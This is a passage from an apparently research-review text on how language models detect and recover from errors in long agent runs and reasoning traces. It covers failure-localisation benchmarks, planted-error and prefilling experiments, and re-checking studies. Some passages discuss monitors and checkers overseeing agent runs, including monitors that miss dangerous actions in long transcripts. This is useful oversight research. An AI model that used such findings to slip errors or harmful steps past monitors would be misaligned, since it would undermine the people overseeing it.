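People also find this task hard. When two annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Experts settled the disagreements and removed unclear cases, so the final labels should be better than these figures suggest, but a perfect score is probably still unrealistic.

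A smaller study had mixed results on length. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) used feedback from other model evaluators to train a model to locate failures in multi-agent systems. On a dataset of short runs, averaging about nine steps, it named the exact step of the failure in 36%, 30%, 40% and 45% of runs, from the shortest group to the longest, with no steady decline. But the groups only ranged from under 2,000 tokens to over 2,900, which is a narrow range for testing the effect of length. On a second dataset, averaging about 50 steps, accuracy was 50% on the shortest group, 17% on the next, and zero on the two longest. None of the methods they compared named the correct step in any run of more than 12,000 tokens. However, each of those groups held only about six runs, and a method that is right one time in six would score zero on six runs about a third of the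 time.

### Reading a run as it unfolds

Some of these studies also test step-by-step reading, which is closer to self-monitoring. The checker sees the run only up to the current step, decides whether that step contains a serious error, and stops at the first one it flags. On LongRCA Bench, the checker found the exact step in 5.3% of runs this way, compared with 7.6% when the same model saw the whole run. Xia and colleagues had a better result with their trained checker. On their longer dataset, it was right in nine runs (37.5%) when reading step by step and four (16.7%) when reading everything at once, though the comparison covers only 24 runs.

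Long runs are especially hard for this kind of reader because every correct step is another chance for a false alarm. At a false alarm rate of 2% per step, it has an 82% chance of judging ten correct steps without a false alarm, but only a 13% chance for 100. Its score can therefore fall sharply as runs get longer, even if it judges each step just as accurately.

False alarms can also lead to more false alarms. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), 44% of a checker's false alarms on reasoning traces were of this kind. Typically, the checker wrongly flagged one early statement and then many of the statements that depended on it.

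Checkers may also blame a step that comes after the real mistake. Xia and colleagues found that several methods often wrongly blamed agents that verify or retrieve information. They suggest this happens because earlier mistakes first become visible there. Those agents also caused many of the real failures, so some of the wrong answers may have been reasonable guesses.

A checker doesn't need to name the exact step of an error to catch it in time. To stop the payment at step 120, it could raise the alarm anywhere between steps 3 and 119. But the benchmarks are easier than live monitoring in one respect, because every run in them failed and the checker knows there is an error to find. They therefore can't measure how often it would interrupt a run that was going well. Zhang and colleagues add that an error may not be recognisable when it happens.

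An agent may not need to know the exact step where a run went wrong to succeed on a second try. Qi and colleagues gave each checker's diagnosis to an agent as advice for retrying the failed task. The average success rate rose from 78.1% to 88.9% with TrajDebug and to 87.3% with a simple prompt that asked for the critical error. The researchers had to tell both checkers which runs had failed, and some of the tasks might have succeeded on a second attempt without advice.

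### Is length the cause?

Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) point out in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* that longer natural agent runs also tend to differ from shorter ones in task difficulty and in the type and position of the error. Any of these differences could lower a checker's score.

The most obvious confounder is problem difficulty. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted DeepSeek-R1's answers to competition maths problems by length. Accuracy peaked at 93.3% among fairly short answers and was 44.4% among the longest tenth. R1 wrote some of the traces in DeltaBench, so the long traces there probably include many in which the model was struggling, and a critic would probably struggle with the same problems. The link between length and accuracy depends on the model. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy on the longest tenth was 84.4%, only a few points below its peak.

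Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs. The annotators found 381, an average of 7.6 per run, with more in longer runs. Only one error per run counted as the right answer. Of the other 331, agents later repaired 62%, 31% persisted to the end, and 7% did no harm. A checker that finds a real error is therefore more likely to be marked wrong in a long run than in a short one.

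In LongRCA Bench, run length varies with the kind of task, so comparing short runs with long ones partly means comparing different tasks. Runs from its web-browsing and service sources average under 60 steps, while those from its software source average 287. With a single prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the exact step of the error in 16.9% of web-browsing runs and 19.4% of service runs, but in only 1.6% of software runs. The pattern is weaker within each source, where accuracy did not consistently fall as the number of steps after the error rose. In the travel-planning and service runs, however, all six methods did worse on the longest third of runs, measured by amount of text, than on the shortest third. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn against treating length as an independent cause.

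The scoring can produce a decline too. A random guess at the exact step is right 5% of the time in a 20-step run and 0.5% of the time in a 200-step run. F1 can also change with the proportion of faulty sections. A checker that catches 60% of faulty sections and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones has an F1 of 0.67 on a trace with 5 faulty and 10 sound sections, but 0.50 on one with 5 faulty and 40 sound sections.

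The labels may also be less reliable for long runs. In Qi and colleagues' benchmark, annotators agreed almost perfectly on the customer-service runs (0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) but less well on the much longer software runs (0.67).

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) separated length from difficulty by testing 16 models on chains of equally easy logical deductions over random symbols. Most models remained reliable at 128 steps, though one small reasoning model fell to 70%. This suggests that the number of steps alone does not usually make models fail. However, the models were doing the steps themselves, and checking someone else's may be different.

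Research on oversight suggests that length can make checking harder. Frontier models in 2026 missed dangerous actions between 2 and 30 times more often in very long transcripts. Han and colleagues found that monitors reviewing more planned actions at once rejected more of the good plans as well as the bad ones.

Researchers can remove some of the confounding by planting the errors themselves. *ReasoningLens* (2026) does this in long reasoning traces because natural errors are spread very unevenly across types. GPT-5.4 filters out traces that already contain errors and inserts errors into the rest. If it misses a natural error, the error stays in the trace unlabeled, and a checker that finds it is penalized for a false alarm.

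## Experiments that plant errors in a model's earlier work

Researchers who plant errors in a model's earlier work can choose the type, location and number of errors, and can run the same model on the same transcript without them for comparison. They can also observe what the model does next when its earlier work is wrong and nobody has asked it to check for errors.

A model reads its earlier output only as text, so a researcher can insert a false sentence into the model's own replies in the transcript, and the model will continue from there. Researchers call this prefilling. Most closed models don't allow it, so most of the evidence comes from open models, which anyone can download and run.

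### A running total with a falsified history

Sinha and colleagues use a running-sum task that removes almost everything that makes a long task hard except its length. The model gets a dictionary that assigns each of 100 words a whole number from −99 to 99. Starting from zero, it looks up one word per turn, adds that word's number to the total, and must reply with the new total without writing out any reasoning. If the first two words are "doubt" (−64) and "adult" (84), the correct replies are −64 and then 20.

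Apart from the two smallest, every Qwen3 and Gemma 3 model was almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models were almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, but they had more trouble when they also had to carry a total from turn to turn.

Accuracy on single turns fell as the runs went on, which contradicts the horizon formula's assumption that step accuracy is constant. Either the growing transcript or the models' own mistakes could have caused the drop, and the rewritten histories separate the two. Any accuracy lost since turn 1 when the history contains no errors must be due to length, and any further loss as the share of errors rises must be due to the errors.

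Accuracy fell both as the history grew longer and as the share of errors in it rose. Three very large models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, so scale had largely removed the effect of length. Their accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt also makes it continue a pattern of wrong totals.

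The experiment measures whether old errors lead to new ones, not whether models catch their errors. A model earns the point for a turn by adding correctly to the previous total, even if that total is false, so a model that noticed the mistake and restored the true total would lose the point.

With thinking enabled, the Qwen3 models did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers give two possible reasons: reinforcement learning rewards success at the task rather than likely continuations, and the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. The traces fit the second reason, since the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. If that reason is right, the models avoided the wrong totals by not using them, rather than by detecting them. It is unclear how this fits the scoring rule, because a model that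 rebuilt the total from the words would not get the number scored as correct. Ordinary step-by-step prompting did not prevent self-conditioning in Gemma 3 models, which still got worse as the share of errors rose, though in that test the history also included flawed reasoning written by a program.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tracked a single planted error on an even easier task. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a ledger one record at a time and numbered each reply, so it only had to add one each time. Without interference, it never miscounted in 8,000 steps. When Serval raised one number by ten at about step 100, the model's count was still exactly ten too high 16 to 20 steps later in all 20 runs. The error from the misread invoice would persist in the same way.

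The evidence for self-conditioning in agents is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores) resembled it. They looked for descriptions of agents repeating earlier mistakes, but such descriptions cannot establish that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

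*Pigeonholing* (2026) has better controls because it chose the mistakes at random. Seven open models answered multiple-choice science questions after seeing wrong answers in the conversation. More than 75% of their wrong choices repeated one of those answers, and the models became more confident after seeing an answer, even a wrong one. The 75% is less striking if the conversation contained several mistakes, because each question has only three wrong options. Once two have appeared, a model picking wrong options at random would repeat one of them two-thirds of the time.

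### Rechecks, shorter histories and reminders

Sinha and colleagues asked the models to recheck their work on every turn, recalculating the whole sum if necessary. This helped the Gemma 3 models only at first and hardly helped the Qwen3 thinking models.

This kind of check takes more work as the run gets longer, which is part of the problem. Recalculating the sum at turn 100 takes 100 look-ups and additions, and a model that recalculated it on every turn would perform 5,050 of them over 100 turns. The earlier formula for scheduling checks was based on every check taking the same amount of work.

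Shortening the visible history worked better. Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer when it could see only its most recent turns, and smaller windows helped more. The running sum suits this remedy unusually well because the model needs only the latest total from its history. Shortening the history doesn't correct existing mistakes, since a wrong total stays wrong after the turn that produced it has dropped out of view. In the accounts example, a short window would make new slips less likely at step 150 but would also hide the invoice.

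A summary can keep some of the information that a window discards. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) builds on the observation that a model can reason reliably with a short context but fail when the same problem comes with a long history. The method compresses the history and has the model imitate its own short-context behaviour, so it needs no outside teacher. The summary may still omit the one fact that would expose an error.

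Serval had the clearest success. When a program supplied the true count before each message, the model returned to the right number in all 20 runs, usually after one step and never after more than two. This is correction by an external checker, because the program already had the correct count. A block of irrelevant text before each record made the model miscount in all 20 runs. A list of the codes already seen, meant to help the model spot duplicate records, reduced its errors on duplicates but also made it miscount in all 20 runs. Repeating the rules before every step led to errors in recognising duplicates within 25 steps in every run. Extra text can therefore help one part of a task while harming another, and a measure of overall success might not show which part was helped or harmed.

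### Does it matter whose error it is?

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge or because it never checks. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these cases by testing the same error in the user's message and in the model's own reply, which the model then continues. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message must have known enough to correct it in its own reply.

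The benchmark has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, 1,313 grade-school maths solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted an error, and 448 solutions with genuine errors by other language models. Tsui calls the gap between the two versions the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own / accuracy when it is the user's)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 20% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 75%. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. In two closed models that allowed prefilling, it was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

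Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 4.5% to 79.3%, not far below its 89.4% with thinking turned on. This is strong evidence that the models were able to correct many of the errors but didn't start to on their own. But every case in the benchmark contains an error, so the score doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

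Reasoning models had small or even slightly negative blind spots. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In five ordinary instruction datasets, the median example contains no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However", because people who write example answers rarely leave their mistakes in. In two large sets of reasoning traces, the median example contains 30 and 170 such words, respectively. Training Llama-3.1-8B to imitate 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, so a model can learn much of this behaviour without doing reinforcement learning itself.

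A model with a small blind spot can still fail to correct many errors. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces had almost no blind spot on the genuine errors, but it got only 49% of those problems right, whether the error was its own or the user's.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested the effect of the label more directly. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In some versions they also repeated the claim verbatim as a user message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. They counted a correction only if the model explicitly called the claim wrong. Qwen2.5-72B did this in 16.7% of maths cases when the claim appeared only in its own reasoning, and in 70.0% when the claim also appeared as a memory entry. Llama-3.3-70B went from 0% to 86.7%. At least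 one external label significantly raised the rate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task.

Repeating the false claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points, so repetition alone does not explain the effect. A general warning to Qwen2.5-72B that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3.3%. The model often worked out the right answer again without mentioning the false claim, and the external labels made no significant difference to final answers.

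A silent correction may be good enough for a maths question, but in the accounts run, an agent that used the right figure for the payment without mentioning the error could still leave the wrong figure in the cash forecast. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in reasoning models, which often gave a correct final answer although their reasoning remained corrupted. A reader would miss the error if they saw only the answer, and might expect a wrong answer if they saw only the trace.

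Each of these combinations had only 30 tasks, all chosen because the model had failed to flag the error unprompted, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 flagged every error under every label in a small check, while Qwen3-30B, with reasoning enabled, flagged 53.3% of errors in its own reasoning and 83.3% when they also appeared as memory entries.

### Recovery from disturbed reasoning

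Other experiments interrupt a model partway through a solution, then let it continue to the final answer. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. A separate model then introduced an error, such as by moving a decimal point or changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5", and the original model finished the solution. The researchers repeated this with openings that another model had written. For six of the models, the table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems each one solved.

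| Model | No planted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

The paper shows that models without reasoning training can correct themselves mid-answer, sometimes with phrases like "Wait a minute". It calls this self-correction robust, but apart from R1, the models lost an average of 61.6 percentage points when the error was in their own opening. QwQ, an early reasoning model, recovered much more often in its own text than in another model's, apparently because the unfamiliar style of the other model's opening did not trigger its usual self-checking.

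Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, compared how well models recognize unhelpful thoughts with how well they recover from them. They used four kinds of unhelpful thought: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered question, and an incorrect solution to the right question. First they showed each thought to a model and asked whether the thought was helpful. Then they placed the thought at the start of the model's own reasoning and let the model continue.

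The larger models identified unrelated thoughts almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell sharply when the same thoughts were placed at the start of their own reasoning. The worst drop for any kind of thought was 92% of the original accuracy. In 29 of 30 sampled failures after short unrelated thoughts, the 70B model re-evaluated its work at least once, but it checked details of the wrong problem without identifying it as the wrong one. Instructing the models to look for mistakes had almost no effect. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points after incorrect solutions and full-length thoughts about an altered question, but accuracy still reached no more than about half its normal level.

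Incorrect solutions are the closest of the four types to an ordinary mistake, and the models were poor at both recognising them and recovering from them, so the contrast between recognition and recovery does not hold here. The models judged these solutions less accurately than they solved the same questions from scratch, though the prompt told them not to solve the question while judging.

By contrast, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found that models nearly always recovered. They took correct traces by nine open reasoning models, cut each one at five points between 10% and 90% of its length, and changed the last step. The changes included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of an unrelated train of thought. Each model then continued its own trace eight times.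 In most settings, most of the eight continuations reached the right answer on nearly every problem. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and smaller models recovered less well. When the researchers planted up to five wrong steps in one trace, separated by normal reasoning, the two strongest models stayed above 99%.

Recovery seems to depend on expressions of doubt, such as "let me check". About 15% of sentences in undisturbed traces expressed doubt. The share jumped immediately after a disturbance and returned to normal within about five sentences. After another model paraphrased the trace so far in a more confident style, the share fell to about 8% in the sentences that followed, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any planted error. After a wrong step, the extra checking lengthened the reasoning by between 9% and 32% in eight models and by 390% in Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

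The same study offers some evidence on whether "Wait" causes false alarms. Some of the inserted steps were correct and came from a different model. Adding "Wait" after them changed the recovery score by less than one point on average, so the word did not seem to make these models abandon correct work.

### What explains the different results

Some of the conflict is only in wording. Silver and colleagues call correction robust, but in their study models without reasoning training usually failed to correct the errors, which agrees with Tsui. Llama 3.3 70B appears in both studies, and Tsui measured its blind spot on grade-school maths at 68.9%. If it solved nearly all of those problems when the error was the user's, it must have corrected about 30% of the errors in its own replies, compared with 43% in the table.

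Training explains much of the remaining differences in results. On short planted errors, reasoning models did better than other models in nearly every comparison. R1 lost about seven points, while Llama lost 53. The running-sum result also fits this pattern, although the thinking models in that experiment may have avoided the errors without detecting them.

Yang and colleagues found that models recovered poorly, while von Recum and colleagues found that they recovered well. Training cannot explain the difference, because the two studies tested several of the same models, but they disturbed the models' reasoning in very different ways. Von Recum and colleagues changed one step in a trace that the model had written itself and that was correct up to that point. Yang and colleagues started the model off with somebody else's text, sometimes an entire wrong solution, with no correct reasoning before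 it. Von Recum and colleagues also used only problems that all their models had solved, which excludes the cases where a model is least able to recognise a mistake. Any of these differences could matter, and neither study varied them one at a time.

It is unclear why model size had opposite effects in the two tests. Larger models were better at recovering from a changed step but worse at recovering from a short unrelated thought at the start. With the unrelated thought, the smallest R1-based model that Yang and colleagues tested was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, and they found the same tendency in three model families. Larger models may be better at continuing whatever they are given, which would match the self-conditioning result, while a correct beginning may keep them on the right problem.

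The experiments show more about when models catch errors than most benchmarks do. In the traces of von Recum and colleagues, models expressed doubt more often than usual only in the first few sentences after the error. In Serval's runs, an error that the model did not correct at once was still there 20 steps later. Together, these results suggest that a model is most likely to catch an error immediately, and that further steps alone don't prompt it to recheck. The evidence is thin, since the two studies used different tasks and one used a model with thinking turned off. If the pattern holds for agents, the model is most likely to discover the misread invoice at step 4, and waiting until step 119 adds little unless new information, such as a supplier's statement, arrives in between.

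### How planted errors differ from a model's own

A model often accepts its own mistakes on rereading, but it may reject a planted one that it was unlikely to write. Planted mistakes can stand out, which would make recovery easier than in real use, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge. They can also push a model out of its usual style, as happened to QwQ, which makes recovery harder. The direction of the bias therefore differs between studies.

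Tsui makes the most direct comparison. Models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of the mistakes they had previously made and left uncorrected when those mistakes were presented as the user's. So whether a mistake is labeled as the model's or the user's accounts for a small share of natural failures. The models may have lacked the knowledge to fix the rest. Tsui stresses that the 64.5% figure results from the controlled design and does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in practice.

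The gap may be wider for stronger models. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, the weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of the strongest model. Most planted errors are wrong numbers or operators, which resemble the calculation mistakes of weaker models.

Von Recum and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-32B write the wrong steps, but the example of one in their paper is actually correct. The problem is about a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times itself when a 5 is placed in front of it. The planted step sets 500 plus the number equal to 12 less than nine times the number, which is what the problem states. One example isn't enough to tell how common this is, but any such cases would inflate the recovery rate for wrong steps. The results for false facts and unrelated text aren't affected.

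The position of an answer can also distort results. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that when a trace ends with an explicit answer line, open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters tend to follow that answer instead of working it out again from the steps. The incorrect solutions that Yang and colleagues used also end with a stated answer, so some of the poor recovery in their tests could come from models copying that answer rather than accepting the reasoning behind it.

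One way to avoid these problems is to have a model continue from its own wrong solutions. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) did this with 131 competition maths problems that every model in the study sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The researchers took a wrong solution by each model, cut it at every tenth of its length, and had the model continue 32 times from each cut. Accuracy fell as more of the wrong solution was included. These beginnings are on-policy, and training on them is meant to improve recovery from early mistakes. But this method gives researchers less control than planting errors does, because they don't choose where the error occurs. A longer beginning is more likely to contain the error, and it also gives the model more wrong reasoning to overcome.

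The tasks are also very different from an agent's work. They are sums, ledgers, puzzles and exam questions, nearly all with one right answer and no irreversible actions. Most of the reasoning traces are short, and only the running sum and the ledger last a hundred turns or more. The models are dated too. The 2026 experiments of Serval, Chen and colleagues, and von Recum and colleagues all used models released in 2025 or earlier, such as Qwen3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer reasoning models may well do better, given how well R1 already did, but this is hard to test in closed models because outside researchers cannot easily plant errors in their private reasoning.

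## Observational studies of unprompted re-checking

To learn how often models check their work in ordinary use, and how often those checks find anything, researchers collect unaltered reasoning traces and agent runs and classify what the models wrote. Experiments with planted errors don't measure these rates, because they only show how models respond to errors a researcher has inserted. The errors in unaltered records are the models' own, which avoids the main weakness of planted errors. But researchers usually have no matching run without the error, or without the check, for comparison.

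### Most re-checks confirm what the model already wrote

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined traces by four open reasoning models on competition maths problems. They split each trace into steps and had GPT-5 mark the steps that explicitly commented on the model's own reasoning, as in "I should check". These reflective steps often made up at least a third of a trace. They were most common on MATH-500, which is easier than the problems from AIME, an American competition for strong school students.

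GPT-5 then separated rethinks, in which the model changes its approach, from re-checks, in which it goes back over an earlier result. In Qwen3-8B's traces, re-checks made up 40% to 58% of reflective steps, depending on the benchmark, and about 85% to 95% of them left the result unchanged. The other models showed a similar pattern. To test GPT-5's labels, a human expert classified 1,000 reflective steps and found 518 rethinks, 428 re-checks that confirmed earlier work and 54 that corrected it (about one re-check in nine). GPT-5 agreed with the expert on 88.7% of the steps.

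These figures don't show that the models check badly. If a model gets 95% of its steps right, even a perfect checker that re-examined steps at random would confirm about 95% of those it checked. Judging the checking requires the share of errors that it catches, which can't be calculated from the labels. GPT-5's labelling instructions put confirming a right result, overlooking a real error and introducing a new one in the same category. The 428 "confirming" re-checks could therefore include failed checks as well as unnecessary ones, much as DeltaBench's count of useless reflections does.

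The result also depends on what counts as useful. Long and colleagues later collected about 10,000 re-checks from older competition problems, and about 30% led to a correction or a change of plan. They used a broader definition of useful, counted each re-check once instead of counting steps, and discarded unclear cases, so the 30% is not directly comparable with the one-in-nine figure.

### What happens without the re-checks

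Long and colleagues also tested the value of the re-checks by suppressing them. When a small classifier detected a sentence that starts a re-check, the software inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking, and the model continued from there. In a second version, the software did this only if more than 80% of the 30 most similar re-checks in the collection had been unnecessary. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

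| Model | No suppression | All detected re-checks suppressed | Only those judged unnecessary suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 64.2% | 65.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% | 83.5% |

Suppressing every detected re-check shortened the traces by 11% to 13% and lowered accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The average losses were 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points, from a baseline with few wrong answers. Qwen3-8B's error rate rose from 19.0% to 20.4%, so its re-checks had prevented about 7% of the wrong answers it would otherwise have given. The figure is also about 7% for the DeepSeek model and 9% for QwQ. These figures are net of any right answers that re-checking spoiled. They may be too low, because the models sometimes resumed a check after the software had suppressed it.

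The selective version shortened the text by 8% to 9% with no clear loss of accuracy. Its small average gains in two models are probably noise, since accuracy fell in eight of the 15 combinations and rose in six. The 2024 AIME set has only 30 problems, so solving one more raises the score by over three points (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*). Long and colleagues reduced this noise by running each AIME problem 16 times, but they ran each problem in their two largest sets only once.

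### Abandoned branches

A model also checks its work when it abandons an approach and tries another. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, studied this in ten reasoning models, using 16 traces from each model for each of 300 competition maths questions and 198 graduate-level science questions. They compared traces on the same question to separate the effect of trace length from that of question difficulty.

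In most of the models, traces were more likely to be right if they were shorter. They were also more likely to be right if a smaller share of their text reviewed earlier work, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on maths when it reviewed more. Feng and colleagues suspected that length and reviewing were only rough signs of how much of the trace the model had spent on failed attempts.

To measure this, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a graph, in which each node is a step and the arrows show how the reasoning moves between steps. Claude also coloured the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. The failed-step fraction is the number of these steps divided by the total number of steps. For example, a 40-step trace that abandons a single attempt of four steps has a failed-step fraction of 0.1, while a trace of the same length that abandons several attempts totalling 24 steps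 has a fraction of 0.6.

In all ten models, traces with a lower failed-step fraction were more likely to be correct, in both maths and science. Neither length nor the amount of reviewing predicted correctness as consistently, probably because a trace can be long when the model is wordy or careful, and neither necessarily reduces accuracy. The researchers also generated 64 traces for each 2025 AIME problem and chose the one with the lowest fraction, which improved accuracy by roughly 5% to 13% over a random choice.

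However, "failed" here means only that the model abandoned the attempt. A trace that reaches a wrong answer without abandoning any attempt has a failed-step fraction of zero, so an agent that misread an invoice and never revised the figure would score well on this measure.

Feng and colleagues then tested whether abandoned attempts do harm or are just a sign that the model is struggling. They took 80 wrong traces by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and cut each one off at the end of an abandoned branch. From there, the model continued each trace eight times with the branch intact, eight times with it deleted, and eight times with a short summary in its place. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

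| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, first abandoned branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last abandoned branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first abandoned branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last abandoned branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points, even though the model had already abandoned it. Replacing the branch with a summary worked almost as well in three of the four cases, so most of the harm seems to come from the detailed text of the failed attempt rather than from the information that it failed. This resembles self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make new ones more likely.

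The size of the effect is uncertain because every trace in the test had ended in a wrong answer. Going back to an earlier point in such a trace might help regardless of which text is removed, and the researchers did not try deleting equally long stretches of successful reasoning. Still, the result suggests that noticing a mistake is only part of repairing it. An agent that finds the misread invoice at step 119 has more than a hundred steps in its context that were written with the wrong figure.

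### Reasoning that runs on

In *ShorterBetter*, Yi, Wang and Li (2025) also found that wrong traces are often longer than right ones. In long traces they saw models repeat themselves, drop promising approaches too soon and keep exploring alternatives after reaching the right answer. Very long traces sometimes stopped making sense altogether.

They then trained two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, to write less. During training, a model answered each problem eight times, and the reward favoured right answers close in length to the shortest right one. The models' output became 50% to 80% shorter, with about the same accuracy. Much of the original text was therefore unnecessary, at least for a model trained to do without it. But this doesn't show that length causes errors, because a model that keeps working until it finds an answer it can accept will write most when it can't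 find one.

A simple length limit would stop some traces that were going to fail, but it would also stop traces that were going to succeed, since a model such as Qwen3-30B-Thinking is usually right even in its longest answers. Another simple rule is to stop once the model writes its first candidate answer. In results that Long and colleagues use for comparison, this rule shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 30% but lowered its accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. Continuing past the first answer had therefore prevented about a fifth of the wrong answers the model would otherwise have given. Long and colleagues suggest that the rule does more damage than suppressing re-checks does because it also removes rethinks.

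Making a model stop checking can also be hard. When Long and colleagues inserted only "No need to check", the model sometimes began the same check again, and the software detected and suppressed it again, in a loop. Using a firmer sentence to declare the matter settled and tell the model to move on worked better. Some loops still remained, so the researchers switched the detector off for three steps after each suppression.

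### Thinking traps

Re-checking can also fail because it never reaches the original mistake. In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the term "thinking trap" for traces in which a model makes a wrong assumption or an unjustified simplification early on and then builds a consistent argument on it. The model may later verify its work or try another method without revising the early mistake.

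One study examined 484 wrong traces by four models on hard maths problems. Another model, which had the correct answers, judged that 89% of the traces contained a trap. The rate ranged from 93% for the smallest model to 80% for the largest. Two people reviewed a sample of 100 judgements, with 93% agreement. About 44% of the traps began in the first fifth of the trace.

The 89% is less striking than it sounds, because any trace that ends in a wrong answer contains at least one error that the model did not repair, and the definition of a trap mainly excludes minor slips. In the more informative restart test, the researchers cut traces at different points and had the model continue from there. For GPT-OSS-20B, 17.5% of continuations reached the right answer when the cut removed the trap, compared with 6.7% when the model continued from one of its own later attempts to question the mistake and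 4.3% when it continued from random points. Two smaller models also did best with the trap removed and worst from random points. Even with the trap removed, more than four in five continuations failed, so many of the problems were probably too hard for the models anyway.

Chen and colleagues used these results to build a restart system. A small, separately trained model reads the trace and predicts where the trap is and how likely the reasoning model is to escape without help. If that chance is at least 60%, the system does nothing. If it is between 10% and 60%, the system deletes everything from the trap onwards and lets the reasoning model continue. If it is 10% or less, the system also makes the reasoning model's choice of tokens more random, or adds an instruction to derive the answer from scratch and list the key constraints.

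This raised average accuracy across five maths and science benchmarks by 1.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 4.6 for the 8-billion and 1.5 for the 20-billion, but accuracy fell from 80.6% to 79.2% for the 120-billion. Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to errors in locating the trap and to the harm done by disturbing reasoning that was nearly correct. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which fewer false alarms are enough to cancel the gains when a model is more accurate.

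Predicting where to restart helped only a little more than using a fixed point. For the 4-billion-parameter model, restarting a quarter of the way through gave 54.1% in one comparison, while restarting from the predicted points gave 56.4%. For GPT-OSS-20B, the difference between the best fixed point and the predicted ones was less than one percentage point.

After reading the first 20% of a trace, the predictor detected traps with an AUROC just above 0.7, and it improved little after about the halfway point. An early warning is therefore possible but not very reliable. As in other verify-and-repair systems, the warning comes from a second model trained for the purpose, not from the reasoning model itself.

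### Early commitment and persistent uncertainty

In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) distinguish committed failure, in which a model settles on a wrong path early, from persistent uncertainty, in which it never really settles. They told the two apart using the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. The model is confident at a given point if one token has nearly all the probability, and uncertain if several tokens are close.

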